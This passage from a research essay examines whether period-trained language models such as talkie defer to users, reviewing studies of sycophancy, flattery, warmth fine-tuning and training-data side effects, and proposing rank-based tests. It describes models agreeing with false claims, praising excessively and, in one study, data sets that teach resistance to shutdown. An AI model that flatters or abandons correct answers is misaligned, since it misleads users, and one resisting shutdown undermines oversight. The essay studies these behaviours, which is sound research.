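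Neither explanation rules out an increase in modern courtesy. Chronologic mostly requires text that might have appeared in an old book, so the model has little occasion to thank the user or offer more help. Even if it did, a few polite words at the start would be only a small part of the answer. The date classifier would also probably accept "Your solicitude does you great credit" as a phrase from 1880.

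The authenticity scores aren't decisive either. The base model scored 32.6 without any chat training, so talkie's score of 32.1 doesn't show that it writes like a modern chatbot. The low score must reflect something that machine-written text can have before any assistant training. The tiny difference between the two scores also doesn't show that post-training left talkie's manner unchanged, because it could have removed some signs of machine authorship, such as rambling, while adding others.

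Underwood and colleagues advise against giving this measure much weight because fine-tuning can raise it so easily. With only 340 training examples, they raised GPT-4.1's score from 11.9 to 88.4. But its score for filling in missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9, so sounding more authentic did not make it a better guide to the period.

To learn about courtesy, a researcher would have to run these classifiers on talkie's ordinary replies to users and score the openings and closings separately from the rest. The classifiers could only show that the openings were unusual for their date. Someone would still have to read them to find out whether they were flattering, and run further tests to find out whether talkie also deferred to its users.

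### Overplayed period manners

The newest commercial models make the opposite mistake and exaggerate whatever now seems most foreign about the past. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where no one would have, and their women can be implausibly pious. When Underwood and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a passage from a given year, the date classifier usually placed it within about four years of the target, but the model scored lower than talkie for authenticity. Reading the answers suggested that this exaggeration was one reason.

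Courtesy is prone to the same exaggeration because readers already think of the Victorians as elaborately polite. Asked for a Victorian view, a model tends to produce stilted references to propriety. A reply full of "my dear sir" and "I remain your most humble servant" may therefore reflect a modern idea of the nineteenth century more than the letters people wrote then. The risk is greater for models such as Mr. Chatterbox, whose training dialogues were modern imitations. The count of polite moves should be used to check for excessive rates of both modern and period courtesies. If a model addresses users as "my good fellow" thirty times as often as period writers addressed strangers that way, the habit is suspect even though the phrase is old.

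Underwood and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5 a mix of real and false sentences about sleeves and asked which could have come from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. One false sentence, written by a language model, described a sleeve with a frill of lace, "which gives a light and graceful effect". Claude correctly identified it as false, explaining that the sentence didn't specify the fabric or the type of sleeve, and that real fashion columns called things graceful only after naming them. The experiment was informal, and Underwood and colleagues are wary of the rather theatrical way models explain their deductions.

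The point about naming things is easy to check, however, and it applies well to compliments, which the Dime Book also recommended making specific. A tester could pair each compliment from a period model with a different user's question. If "Your inquiry does credit to your understanding" fits a question about drains as well as one about Rome, the model was probably not responding to anything in the question.

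## Whether flattering language goes with deferential judgement

If a tester finds that talkie praises questions thirty times as often as magazine editors did, and that its compliments would suit any user, the habit is almost certainly modern. But the tester still doesn't know whether talkie will stick to a correct answer when a user disputes it, or tell a user that his sonnet is bad.

Nearly all the evidence on this link comes from models that were trained on web text and had usually gone through modern post-training before the experiments. Some of it should carry over to a model trained on old books, but some may depend on habits that a model could learn only from modern text.

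### Two views of a compliment

On one view, the assistant register is a surface habit. Deleting "What an excellent question!" from a reply about the fall of the Roman republic leaves the explanation unchanged. Polite words can also lose their literal meaning through routine use, as "your obedient servant" did. Moreover, a strict judge has little reason to reject praise in a correct answer, but will mark down an answer that is wrong because it agrees with a mistaken user. Preference tuning could therefore make a model much more flattering without making it any more compliant.

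The opposing view is that flattery and deference have a common cause. A judge who favours compliments presumably finds them pleasant, and agreement is pleasant too. In Brown and Levinson's terms, both protect the user's positive face. A model trained by such a judge learns to please, which affects its verdicts as well as its language, though compliments are the most visible sign. Flattery would then be evidence of deference even if neither caused the other.

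A simple formula shows where the two views differ. Suppose that a judge's hidden score for a reply is

r = a·p + b·g + c·t

Here p is 1 if the reply praises the user, g is 1 if it agrees with the user, and t is 1 if it is correct; otherwise each is 0. The weights a, b and c are how much the judge values praise, agreement and correctness. Frequent flattery after preference tuning suggests that a was positive. The flattery is evidence about b only if judges who like praise also tend to like agreement. If c is larger than b, even a judge who likes agreement will not teach a model to endorse falsehoods.

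Take an invented judge with a and b both at 0.5 and c at 3, and set the penalty β for moving away from the original model at 0.1, as in the earlier examples:

| The model's choice | Difference in reward | Effect on the odds at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Praise the user or not, with the same answer | 0.5 | 148 times higher for praise |
| Agree or stay neutral on a matter of taste | 0.5 | 148 times higher for agreement |
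| Endorse a false claim or correct it | −2.5 | 72 billion times lower for endorsement |

This judge would make a model more flattering and more compliant on matters of taste, but firmer about facts. Real judges do not add up points so neatly. They also miss errors, and when a judge can't tell that an answer is wrong, a correct answer gets no extra credit and the judge may prefer whichever answer agrees with the user. Still, the example suggests that flattery could be a fair sign of deference when a model judges a user's poetry or quarrels, but a poor one on factual questions such as the date of a battle.

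### What judges have rewarded

The best-known evidence that judges reward agreement comes from a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. They analysed pairs of replies that people had compared for use in training, and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. In further tests, people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written reply that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. So b was positive for those judges, and sometimes larger than c. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged talkie's replies, is several generations newer than the models in that study.

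The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows flattery and agreement increasing together in a commercial product. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained that the company had been trying to improve the model's default personality. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

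OpenAI attributed part of the change to a new reward signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In terms of the formula, the ratings probably rewarded both praise and agreement, while the relative weight on correctness fell.

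This is what the common-cause view predicts, but the episode was not a controlled experiment. According to the passages Willison quoted from the longer account, OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and thought that several changes that each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. The company did not report how much each change contributed, or whether the most flattering replies were also the ones that deferred to the user.

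OpenAI's checks before release had also focused on manner. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company told its testers to look at tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but it did well when real users compared versions, and the company released it.

Users who click thumbs-up on a flattering reply have been flattered themselves, whereas Talkie's judge, Claude Sonnet, rated how well replies to someone else followed instructions. The judge could still have learned from human ratings that flattering and agreeable replies are good, so this difference weakens the comparison with GPT-4o but doesn't rule it out.

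### Training models to be warm

The strongest evidence for a link comes from an experiment that tried to change only the models' manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations, making each reply warmer while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five modern models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. No judge compared answers at this stage, so the experiment tested supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning.

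Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small language model, to calculate how much more probable each reply was after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers used the models from the end of the second pass. People also rated the new replies as warmer.

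The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with definite answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised these rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points does not represent this average effect.

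They also added a sentence about the user to each question, such as a feeling or a mistaken guess at the answer:

| What the user added | Extra errors in the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A warm model was therefore most likely to err when the user was sad or mistaken. Warmth added 11 points to the error rate when the user stated a false belief, but it also added about 7 when the user stated no belief. Only the difference of about 4 points can be attributed to greater deference to what the user said. The rest is a more general loss of accuracy, though part of it may be related to deference, since a question about a popular myth can invite agreement without stating a belief. In the Oxford Internet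 Institute's summary of the study, a warm model asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina might begin, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together."

Several checks make it unlikely that the training simply damaged the models. They did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but the increase in errors was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

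In the most useful check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold tone (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Fine-tuning on rewritten replies therefore did not in itself cause the warm models' extra errors, although warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

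The cold models also give some support to the surface view. Although adding warmth made verdicts worse, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o performed much as they had before cold training. The original models already made more errors when users stated false beliefs, so these two seem to have kept most of their deference after losing their friendly manner. Removing the compliments from a period model probably wouldn't make it firmer.

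System prompts that asked for warmth had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. That test did not change the models' parameters, so the link between manner and accuracy must already have been there.

The study does not isolate the effect of compliments. Its warm replies included empathy, informal language, words such as "we" and validating language, which is already close to agreement. Adding only "Great question!" to otherwise unchanged replies might have a much smaller effect, or none.

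Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The models may have learned from human writing that warmth and accommodation go together, because people often soften or withhold the truth when they are being kind. Or human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during the models' earlier preference tuning. A period model could have learned a version of the same association from old books. The Dime Book told gentlemen to let a lady win in any encounter of wit, and a model that learns to compliment from such a passage may also learn to concede. The second explanation could not apply to a period base model, which has had no preference tuning.

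### Praise and agreement inside a model

Researchers can also look for the two habits in a model's internal activity. Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared the activations in replies with and without a given behaviour. They used simple arithmetic and facts. For example, a user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model might agree or disagree, with or without first calling the user brilliant. They included only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for deference.

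For each behaviour they calculated a direction:

w = (average activations with the behaviour) − (average activations without it)

They then compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, a modern model, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical in the early layers (about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

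Separate directions could still feed into the same behaviour, so the researchers also intervened. They added a multiple of w to the activations while the model was writing:

h′ = h + α·w

Here h is the original activations, h′ the altered ones, and α sets the strength of the push. If praise and agreement shared a mechanism, a push towards one should also have produced more of the other. The figures below are averages over all layers, in percentage points:

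| Model | Behaviour targeted | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreement with false claims | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These results are good evidence that a model can become more flattering without becoming more compliant. But the researchers inserted the praise themselves, and saying "You are brilliant" before a sum has no bearing on the answer. Praise for a user's argument might be harder to separate from agreement with it. The more realistic tests covered only agreement, because no comparable test of praise existed. The methods would also miss any connection that is not represented as a direction.

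Even if flattery and agreement are separate inside the model, preference tuning can strengthen both when the judge favours both. Vennemeyer and colleagues make a similar point about earlier researchers, who increased or reduced "sycophancy" as if it were a single trait. A direction averaged over several kinds of sycophancy overlaps with each of them, so steering along it changes them together. The experiment therefore shows that flattery and deference don't always have to rise and fall together, but not how often they do.

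A model can represent different kinds of agreement differently. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) distinguished giving way on a fact from giving way on an opinion. The directions for the two were very similar in Gemma-3-12B (cosine similarity 0.84) but not in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). For each model, they also trained a simple classifier to recognise giving way on facts from the model's activations, then tested it on opinions. The classifier's score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.91 to 0.61 in Llama but only from 0.98 to 0.91 in Gemma.

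They did not study praise, but the difference between the two models is a reason not to assume that talkie is organised like either of them. It also means that a period model could hold firm on dates and authors but still adopt its user's opinion of a novel.

### Praise that is itself a verdict

The surface view works best for praise that is separate from the answer. If a user asks whether his essay on Tennyson is any good, and the model calls it a work of rare insight, the praise is the answer. If the essay is poor, the model has misjudged it, whether or not it would defer to the user in an argument about dates.

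Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, devised a way to measure when praise is excessive. Praise for solving 5 + 5 may suit a small child but not a professor of mathematics, so their measure takes account of both the quality of the work and what one would expect of the person:

W = α·σ(β₀ + β₁·(V − E))

X = max(0, P − W)

V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the quality expected from that user, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and α, β₀ and β₁ are constants fitted to human judgements (unrelated to the α and β in earlier formulas). W is the amount of praise the user deserves, P is the amount given, and X is the excess. The researchers calculated X separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, and combined the three.

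By this measure, excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, talkie's judge, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude praised excessively in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 1.3% of those about economics, but in 41.9% of those about moral reasoning. Two of the researchers labelled replies by hand and put Claude's rate for moral reasoning lower, at 29.6%, but found the same contrast between subjects. In one case, a therapist gave a shallow justification and Claude called it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally".

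This pattern resembles that of the invented judge described earlier. Correctness limits what a model can praise when an answer is plainly right or wrong, but moral questions impose no comparable limit. The amount of praise also depended little on merit. Claude's average praise rose only from 0.51 to 2.06 between the least and most deserving tenths of exchanges. Asking "What do you think?" after the contribution raised Claude's rate of excessive praise from 10.0% to 13.9%, and GPT-5.4's from 7.1% to 15.2%.

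A model's own replies are only indirect evidence of what it rewards in another model's replies. Claude might overpraise users and still rate talkie lower for doing the same. But if Claude prefers replies like its own, talkie's builders had more reason to worry about replies on morals and literature than about replies on history or chemistry.

These results suggest treating "What an excellent question!" differently from "Your essay shows a remarkable understanding of the poet." The first could be a stock phrase, while the second makes a claim a tester can check. "Your solicitude does you great credit" falls between them, because it judges the user's conduct but could fit almost any worried person.

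### How often the two appear together

People who read whole conversations tend to see flattery and agreement together. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view and not questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation).

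The correlation between uncritical agreement and obsequiousness was 0.61 in the second study and 0.49 in the third, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These figures probably exaggerate the natural link, because in both studies the researchers told some chatbots to be agreeable and flattering and others to challenge the user. The correlation would have been lower if the studies had also included chatbots that flattered users while criticizing them and chatbots that agreed brusquely.

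Excitement was less strongly related to uncritical agreement, at 0.26 and 0.37. People trusted the enthusiastic chatbots somewhat more and the obsequious ones less. "I shall be happy to assist you" is closer to excitement than to flattery, so saying one is happy to help is probably weaker evidence of deference than a compliment.

There seems to be no published study designed to compare polite but firm models with curt but compliant ones. The cold models in the warmth study come closest to being curt but compliant. *Sycophantic Praise* allows for polite but firm models, since under its definitions a model can praise a user excessively and still disagree, but it did not measure how often that happened.

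*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) hypothesises three ways in which a model might be sycophantic: quiet compliance with a warm manner, enthusiastic flattery, and cautious deference full of hedges. It suggests that these may be triggered by factors such as group pressure, appeals to status and the risk of conflict. The third is easy to imagine in a period model. A Victorian clerk contradicted by his employer might have said only "As you please, sir", which a search for compliments would miss.

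### How far a narrow style can spread

Training on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour far outside it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a modern model to give outdated names for birds. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

This is evidence that training a model on a style can change more than its style. If fine-tuning on old bird names can make a model respond as if it were in a different year, then fine-tuning on modern courtesies might change the role a period model adopts and how it treats its duties to the user. But the modern model had been trained on a great deal of text about the nineteenth century before it was fine-tuned. A model trained only on old text has seen nothing about AI assistants, so fine-tuning it on modern courtesies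 can't trigger all the associations with assistants that a modern model has learned.

One explanation for such effects is that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of writer and character, and post-training makes some of them more likely to speak. On this persona account, the bird names were more probable from a naturalist of 1840 than from a modern one, so training on them favoured the older character along with his beliefs. In symbols,

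P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A character gains if he was likely to have written the training examples.

For a period model, the result would depend on who gives compliments in old books. Mr Collins, the clergyman in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, flatters his patroness Lady Catherine and defers to her in everything. A kindly schoolmaster may praise a pupil's question and then tell him that he is wrong. The numbers below are invented, and assume that each character decides separately whether to praise and whether to correct:

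| Character | Share before training | Praises a question | Corrects a mistake | Share after three replies that praise | Share after three that praise and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 1% | 50% | 2% | 86% | Under 0.1% |
| Schoolmaster | 20% | 10% | 60% | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| Plain informant | 79% | 0.2% | 50% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

On their own, the compliments make the model more like Mr Collins, but the same compliments make it more like the schoolmaster when each comes with a correction. If the persona account is right, a tester therefore can't judge deference well from flattery alone and would need to know what accompanied the compliments in training. However, real training adjusts billions of parameters and need not select a single coherent character.

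The role a prompt gives a model can also strongly affect how often it agrees. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) put the same statements of opinion to a model in three settings. The model agreed with 93% of them, whichever side they took, when the prompt cast it as a casual friend, compared with 5% when the prompt gave it no role and 2% when the prompt cast it as an expert giving an honest assessment. The friendly manner and the agreement came from the same instruction, so the test cannot show whether one caused the other. It does suggest that if post-training taught talkie to treat every user as a friend, this could affect how often talkie agrees with users as well as how it greets them.

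Builders can't always find such effects by reading the training examples. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to produce 6,575 sets of about 150 requests and replies. Each set looked ordinary but taught a model some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting being shut down. Machine-learning researchers read some of the sets and tried to predict a behaviour each set would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

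They looked for side effects deliberately, so the large number of sets shows what is possible, not how often it happens by accident. A set also counted if it raised the behaviour clearly above its usual rate, even if the new rate was still low. Besides the persona account, Ye and colleagues mention explanations for these effects based on ordinary learning from the data and on the geometry of a model's internal representations.

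In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from examples that have no visible connection with that trait. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made one model, the teacher, prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to owls and trained a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student also came to prefer owls. The effect depended largely on the two models having started from the same parameters. When they do, the small adjustments that help the student imitate the teacher's numbers also tend to make it more like the teacher in other ways. A student that started from different parameters encodes its knowledge differently, so learning the same numbers doesn't tend to have this effect.

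Talkie and Claude do not share a starting point, so talkie probably did not pick up Claude's attitude to users from hidden patterns of this kind. The same goes for GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox, even though they trained on whole replies by modern models.

This protection is incomplete. Ye and colleagues developed their data sets on one small model, but many of them had the same side effect on models from other families, so some unexpected effects do transfer between unrelated models. They also describe earlier work that gave models new traits by selecting pairs from ordinary preference data, and talkie learned from preference pairs when Claude was its judge.

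A judge can also teach deference directly. If Claude preferred the replies in which talkie gave way to the user, talkie would have learned from those choices to give way, whatever its starting point. Someone with the record of Claude's choices could check this by taking the pairs in which only one reply agreed with the user and counting how often Claude chose that reply.

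## Finding out why a period model defers

Anyone without the record of Claude's choices has to work from talkie's behaviour. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often period models flatter their users or give way to them. Luo and colleagues tested such models on historical events, school science, everyday scenes and simple instructions, but did not test whether a model would keep a correct answer when it was disputed. The tests below are therefore proposals, adapted from experiments on modern models.

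### Five possible causes

Suppose talkie correctly dates the Great Exhibition to 1851, the user insists on 1853, and talkie defers. At least five things could explain this.

A modern judge may have rewarded agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that the preference datasets developers use in post-training implicitly reward several kinds of sycophancy. Talkie's judge rated how well replies followed instructions, and may have treated a user's false correction as an instruction.

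Old text may have taught the model to defer to rank. Servants in Victorian novels seldom contradict their employers, and a shopkeeper who corrected a lord risked losing the lord's business. A model could learn from enough such scenes that people usually accept a correction from someone of higher rank.

The genre of the tuning data may matter more than when it was written. Breen suggests in Res Obscura that post-training on the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, would give talkie the conversational reflexes of witnesses and accused criminals. A witness under cross-examination has good reason to stick to a date that a dinner guest in the etiquette manuals would have good reason not to argue about.

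How the user phrases a message could also cause the deference. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that models are more sycophantic in response to assertions than to questions, and even more so when the user claims to be certain.

Finally, the model may not know the answer well. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer because it yields to pressure despite knowing better, or because it never reliably knew. A model that is unsure of an answer such as 1851 might drop it after any interruption.

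| Possible cause | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Modern judge | Roughly equal yielding to every speaker, and more after preference tuning than before |
| Rank in old text | More yielding to higher ranks, already visible in the base model |
| Genre of the tuning data | More yielding in a letter or drawing-room conversation than in an examination |
| User's manner | More yielding to confident wording, whatever the speaker's rank |
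| Incapacity | Yielding even to remarks that have nothing to do with the answer |

Several causes may operate at once, so a tester should expect to estimate how much each contributes.

### Where giving way begins in modern models

Researchers have mostly blamed preference tuning for sycophancy, because judges often reward agreement, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). But in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that a base model strongly preferred answers matching a user's stated views. The blogger nostalgebraist disputed this for OpenAI's base models in the post *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*.

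In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of modern models from five families, ranging from base models to finished releases, on multiple-choice questions. When someone's claim about the answer came before the question, every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time".

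When the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models largely kept their correct answers. The released, post-trained versions dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held with low confidence. They were even more likely to drop a correct answer when the user named an alternative. After the reply "I think the answer is B", they switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came before the question, it changed their answers on only 12% to 52%.

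If period models are similar, any deference to rank should already be present in talkie's base model, while giving way to an objection that offers no reason should appear only after post-training. The comparison is imperfect because a professor's opinion is evidence about his subject, but an earl's title is hardly evidence about the Great Exhibition.

Preference tuning may not be the most important stage of post-training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, each model's score on each of three sycophancy benchmarks was at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons.

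This does not rule out talkie's judge as a source of its deference. In that study, frontier models that had themselves been preference-tuned wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and Yang and colleagues could not measure this indirect influence. Talkie's first fine-tuning used old manuals instead, so most of its exposure to modern assistants came from the judge and the later practice conversations with Claude Opus. The manuals may also have contributed. The examples that Yang and colleagues found most closely associated with sycophancy tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad", which are common in Victorian letter-writing guides.

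The two studies seem to conflict about base models. In one of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, base models changed from a correct answer to a wrong one at rates of 59% to 78%, higher than after any later training stage. But the user's rebuttals in that benchmark escalated from a simple objection to arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' challenge gave no reason. A base model that can't answer a question reliably may continue whatever confident text comes last, which would reflect a lack of ability rather than a tendency to please the user.

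### How stated status changes modern models' answers

The existing experiment closest to a test of rank is in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026). They gave three modern models medical questions, each followed by a hint that named the same wrong answer but attributed it to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect. The physician's hint reduced accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The effects of the third-year student's and chief resident's hints fell in between.

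*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found almost the opposite when users described their own expertise. A user's opinion alone made models agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, but claiming to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed no model's rate by more than 4.4%. One difference may be that the physician was a third party quoted in the prompt, while the beginner was the user.

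Kumar and Chopra found evidence inside models that it matters whether a claim comes from the user or from a source the user cites. They compared a wrong answer attributed to a "verified source" with the same answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. In three model families, removing the internal direction associated with the source cut agreement with the source by 65 to 80 percentage points, but had much less effect on agreement with the user. Removing the user's direction did the reverse. A tester should therefore make the earl the user in some trials and have an ordinary user quote him in others.

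*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to testing social rank. Its prompts vary the user's expertise, the social pressure, and whether the user ranks above or below the AI, for example by adding "I always trust AI expertise." Victorian hierarchy had more levels, most of which had little to do with expertise.

### The same correction from four speakers

The tester asks talkie for the date of an event and keeps the conversation only if the answer is right. The tester then makes five copies of the conversation. In four of them, the user makes the same false correction, such as "You are mistaken. It took place in 1853." Before the correction, the user claims to be an earl in one copy, a tradesman in another and a scullery maid in a third, and gives no description in the fourth. In the fifth copy, the user makes an irrelevant remark instead of the correction, such as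 "It has rained here since breakfast", and asks for the date again.

All the rates below are invented. They show the percentage of correct answers the model would abandon under three pure causes and one mixture:

| What the model hears | Rank deference | Assistant sycophancy | Incapacity | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from an earl | 52% | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| Correction from a tradesman | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
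| Correction from a scullery maid | 22% | 42% | 47% | 40% |
| Correction from an unnamed stranger | 33% | 41% | 45% | 48% |
| Irrelevant remark | 3% | 4% | 43% | 12% |

In the mixture, the model abandons 12% of its answers for no good reason. A correction from even the lowest-ranking speaker raises that rate by 28 points, and replacing the maid with the earl raises it by another 22. A real result would probably resemble this mixture more than any of the pure cases.

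Because every speaker disputes the same answers, the tester can compare them event by event. Let b be the number of events on which the model yields only to the earl, c the number on which it yields only to the maid, and n the total. The difference in yielding and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose that in the rank deference column n is 248, b is 87 and c is 12. Then d is about 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 23 to 37. That interval is easily narrow enough to distinguish deference to rank from equal yielding, but too wide to measure a difference of two or three points between the tradesman and the stranger.

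### Controls

The earl and the scullery maid differ in sex as well as rank, and the Dime Book has a rule that gentlemen should let a lady win. The test should therefore also have a countess and a boot-boy make the same corrections. If the model yields more to the maid than to the boot-boy, it may be following that rule.

The earl and the maid also differ in schooling. A reader in 1860 might reasonably have trusted an earl over a maid on Roman history, so talkie's deference to him could reflect his likely knowledge rather than his rank. Adding a poor schoolmaster, who has low rank but is knowledgeable, would help separate the two explanations. So would asking how to black a grate, which the maid ought to know best. If talkie prefers the earl's opinion even on that question, rank is the better explanation.

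Every speaker needs to use the same words. If a maid speaks in dialect and an earl in polished sentences, the tester can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of manner. The tester can then vary manner separately by writing a hesitant and an insistent version for each speaker. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) offers a modern template, in which users propose the same wrong answer neutrally ("Consider this new answer option"), assertively ("I think the answer is") or on the authority of an attending physician or senior economist.

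Merely mentioning a wrong answer can also make a model more likely to repeat it. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim that the answer was B. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that for short factual answers, the wording of the answer, rather than the user's stance, accounts for almost all of the effect. The tester therefore needs a remark that contains the false date without presenting it as the answer, such as "My aunt was born in 1853." If the model gives the false date more often after the correction than after this remark, only the difference is a response to the correction.

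To test whether genre influences the model, the tester can put the whole exchange into a letter, a dinner conversation or a school examination. The tester should randomize the order of these settings and the choice of false dates, and start a new conversation for each trial so that one concession does not encourage the next.

### Using only what the model knows

Testing whether a model abandons correct answers requires questions it first answers correctly. Talkie's conversational version passed Luo and colleagues' strict test for 34.5% of 719 events, which leaves about 248 to use. The better version of TypewriterLM would leave about 36, GPT-1900 about 28, and the smaller models almost none.

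Even 248 may be too many, because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess. The tester should ask about each event several times in different words and keep only the events that talkie always gets right. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy* sorts answers in a similar way, by whether the model was right without pressure and whether it changed its answer under pressure. Only a change from a correct answer counts as yielding despite knowledge. Screening the events makes the test fairer but also easier to pass, since talkie will presumably hold more firmly to the dates it knows best.

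Yao and colleagues measure firmness directly. They compare the model's probability for its own answer with its probability for the wrong answer that someone suggests, before and after the suggestion:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before − gap after

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose an earl's correction gives a push of 1.5 in a base model with a gap of 1, and a push of 3 in a tuned model with a gap of 6. Only the base model changes its answer, although the correction moved the tuned model twice as far. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, post-training made the preferred answer's typical lead over the next-best answer about two to twenty times as large. A model can therefore respond strongly to rank but rarely change its answers, so the tester should compare the push for answers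 with similar original gaps.

### Comparing the base, tuned and web-trained versions

Talkie's "modern twin", the base model that Levine and colleagues trained on web pages, used the same amount of computation in training. According to talkie-lm, these versions are public:

| | Trained on text from before 1931 | Trained on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Public | Public |
| Tuned for conversation | Public | Not listed |

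Comparing the two base models shows what old text contributes. If the gap between the earl and the maid is wider in talkie's base than in the twin, the old books probably caused the difference, since neither model has been trained with a judge. If the gap is the same, the web contains enough deference to titles to produce it too. Comparing talkie's base with its tuned version then shows whether post-training widened the gap, narrowed it or made the model yield more to everyone.

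The lack of a tuned twin limits what anyone can conclude about the judge. To see whether the same manuals and judge affect a web-trained model differently, someone would have to repeat talkie's post-training on the twin. They would also need to save a copy after each stage to separate the judge's effect from that of the manuals.

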